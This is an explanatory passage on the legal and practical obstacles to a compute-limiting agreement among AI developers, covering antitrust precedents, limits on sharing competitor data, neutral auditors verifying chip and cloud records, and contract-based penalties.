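A company has no lawful intelligence service. It can buy satellite images, read permits and notice whom a rival is hiring, but hacking the rival or paying its employees for secrets is a crime in most countries. A government agency that discovers a violation can't easily help, because its information is secret and sharing it with one company would favour that company over the rest. In 2015 the United States and China also promised each other not to support cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage.

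Competition law is a further difficulty. Competitors who agree to limit what they produce are usually breaking it, and agreeing to limit technology can break it too. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine because it had revealed the arrangement. A regulator could see a promise between companies not to train larger models in a similar way, whatever the motive.

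The companies would reply that their purpose was safety, but American courts may not accept this. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineers' association's rule against its members competing on price. The association argued that price competition would make engineering less safe. The Court held that antitrust law does not allow the defence that competition itself is harmful. Courts might be more willing to accept a narrow limit on dangerous training, especially if the companies could show that it left them free to compete in everything else. Without approval in advance, the companies would still be taking a considerable risk, which Congress could remove by exempting them from antitrust law.

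The law also restricts what rivals can tell each other. A declaration listing every planned training run would reveal when competitors intended to release their products. In 2023, American authorities withdrew guidance that had described a legally safe way to exchange sensitive data in health care, and that other industries had also relied on. A third party had to collect the data, which had to be at least three months old, and each published figure had to combine data from at least five companies, with none contributing more than a quarter. These conditions would have suited a compute agreement badly anyway, because a forbidden run can finish in three months and there are few leading developers whose data could be combined.

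So a neutral auditor would have to do nearly all the verification. The companies would give it their chip inventories, cloud bills and training records, and it would tell the others only whether each had kept its promise. Something like this already happens in mergers, where outside lawyers see both companies' secrets and pass on only summaries. Financial auditors also ask a client's bank to confirm the balance directly, and a compute auditor could similarly ask chip sellers, cloud companies and utilities to confirm what they had supplied. The embedded evaluators that some developers have promised could help check the records against what people inside the companies are doing.

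All of this depends on contracts, so the auditor can question only those who have agreed to answer. If a developer rented 32,000 chips through a shell company, the auditor could not subpoena the shell, search its offices or inspect its customs records. It would also have no intelligence agency to send it tips and would have to hope that an employee spoke up. The companies could make that easier by promising in the contract not to enforce confidentiality clauses against anyone who reported to the auditor.

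Penalties would also have to come from the contract. Each company could deposit a large sum that it would forfeit for a violation, though a company that expected to win the market might be willing to lose even $1 billion. The other companies could also reserve the right to resume training if the auditor found a violation or could no longer confirm that a company was complying. For that threat to deter a three-month training run, the auditor would have to report more often than once a quarter.
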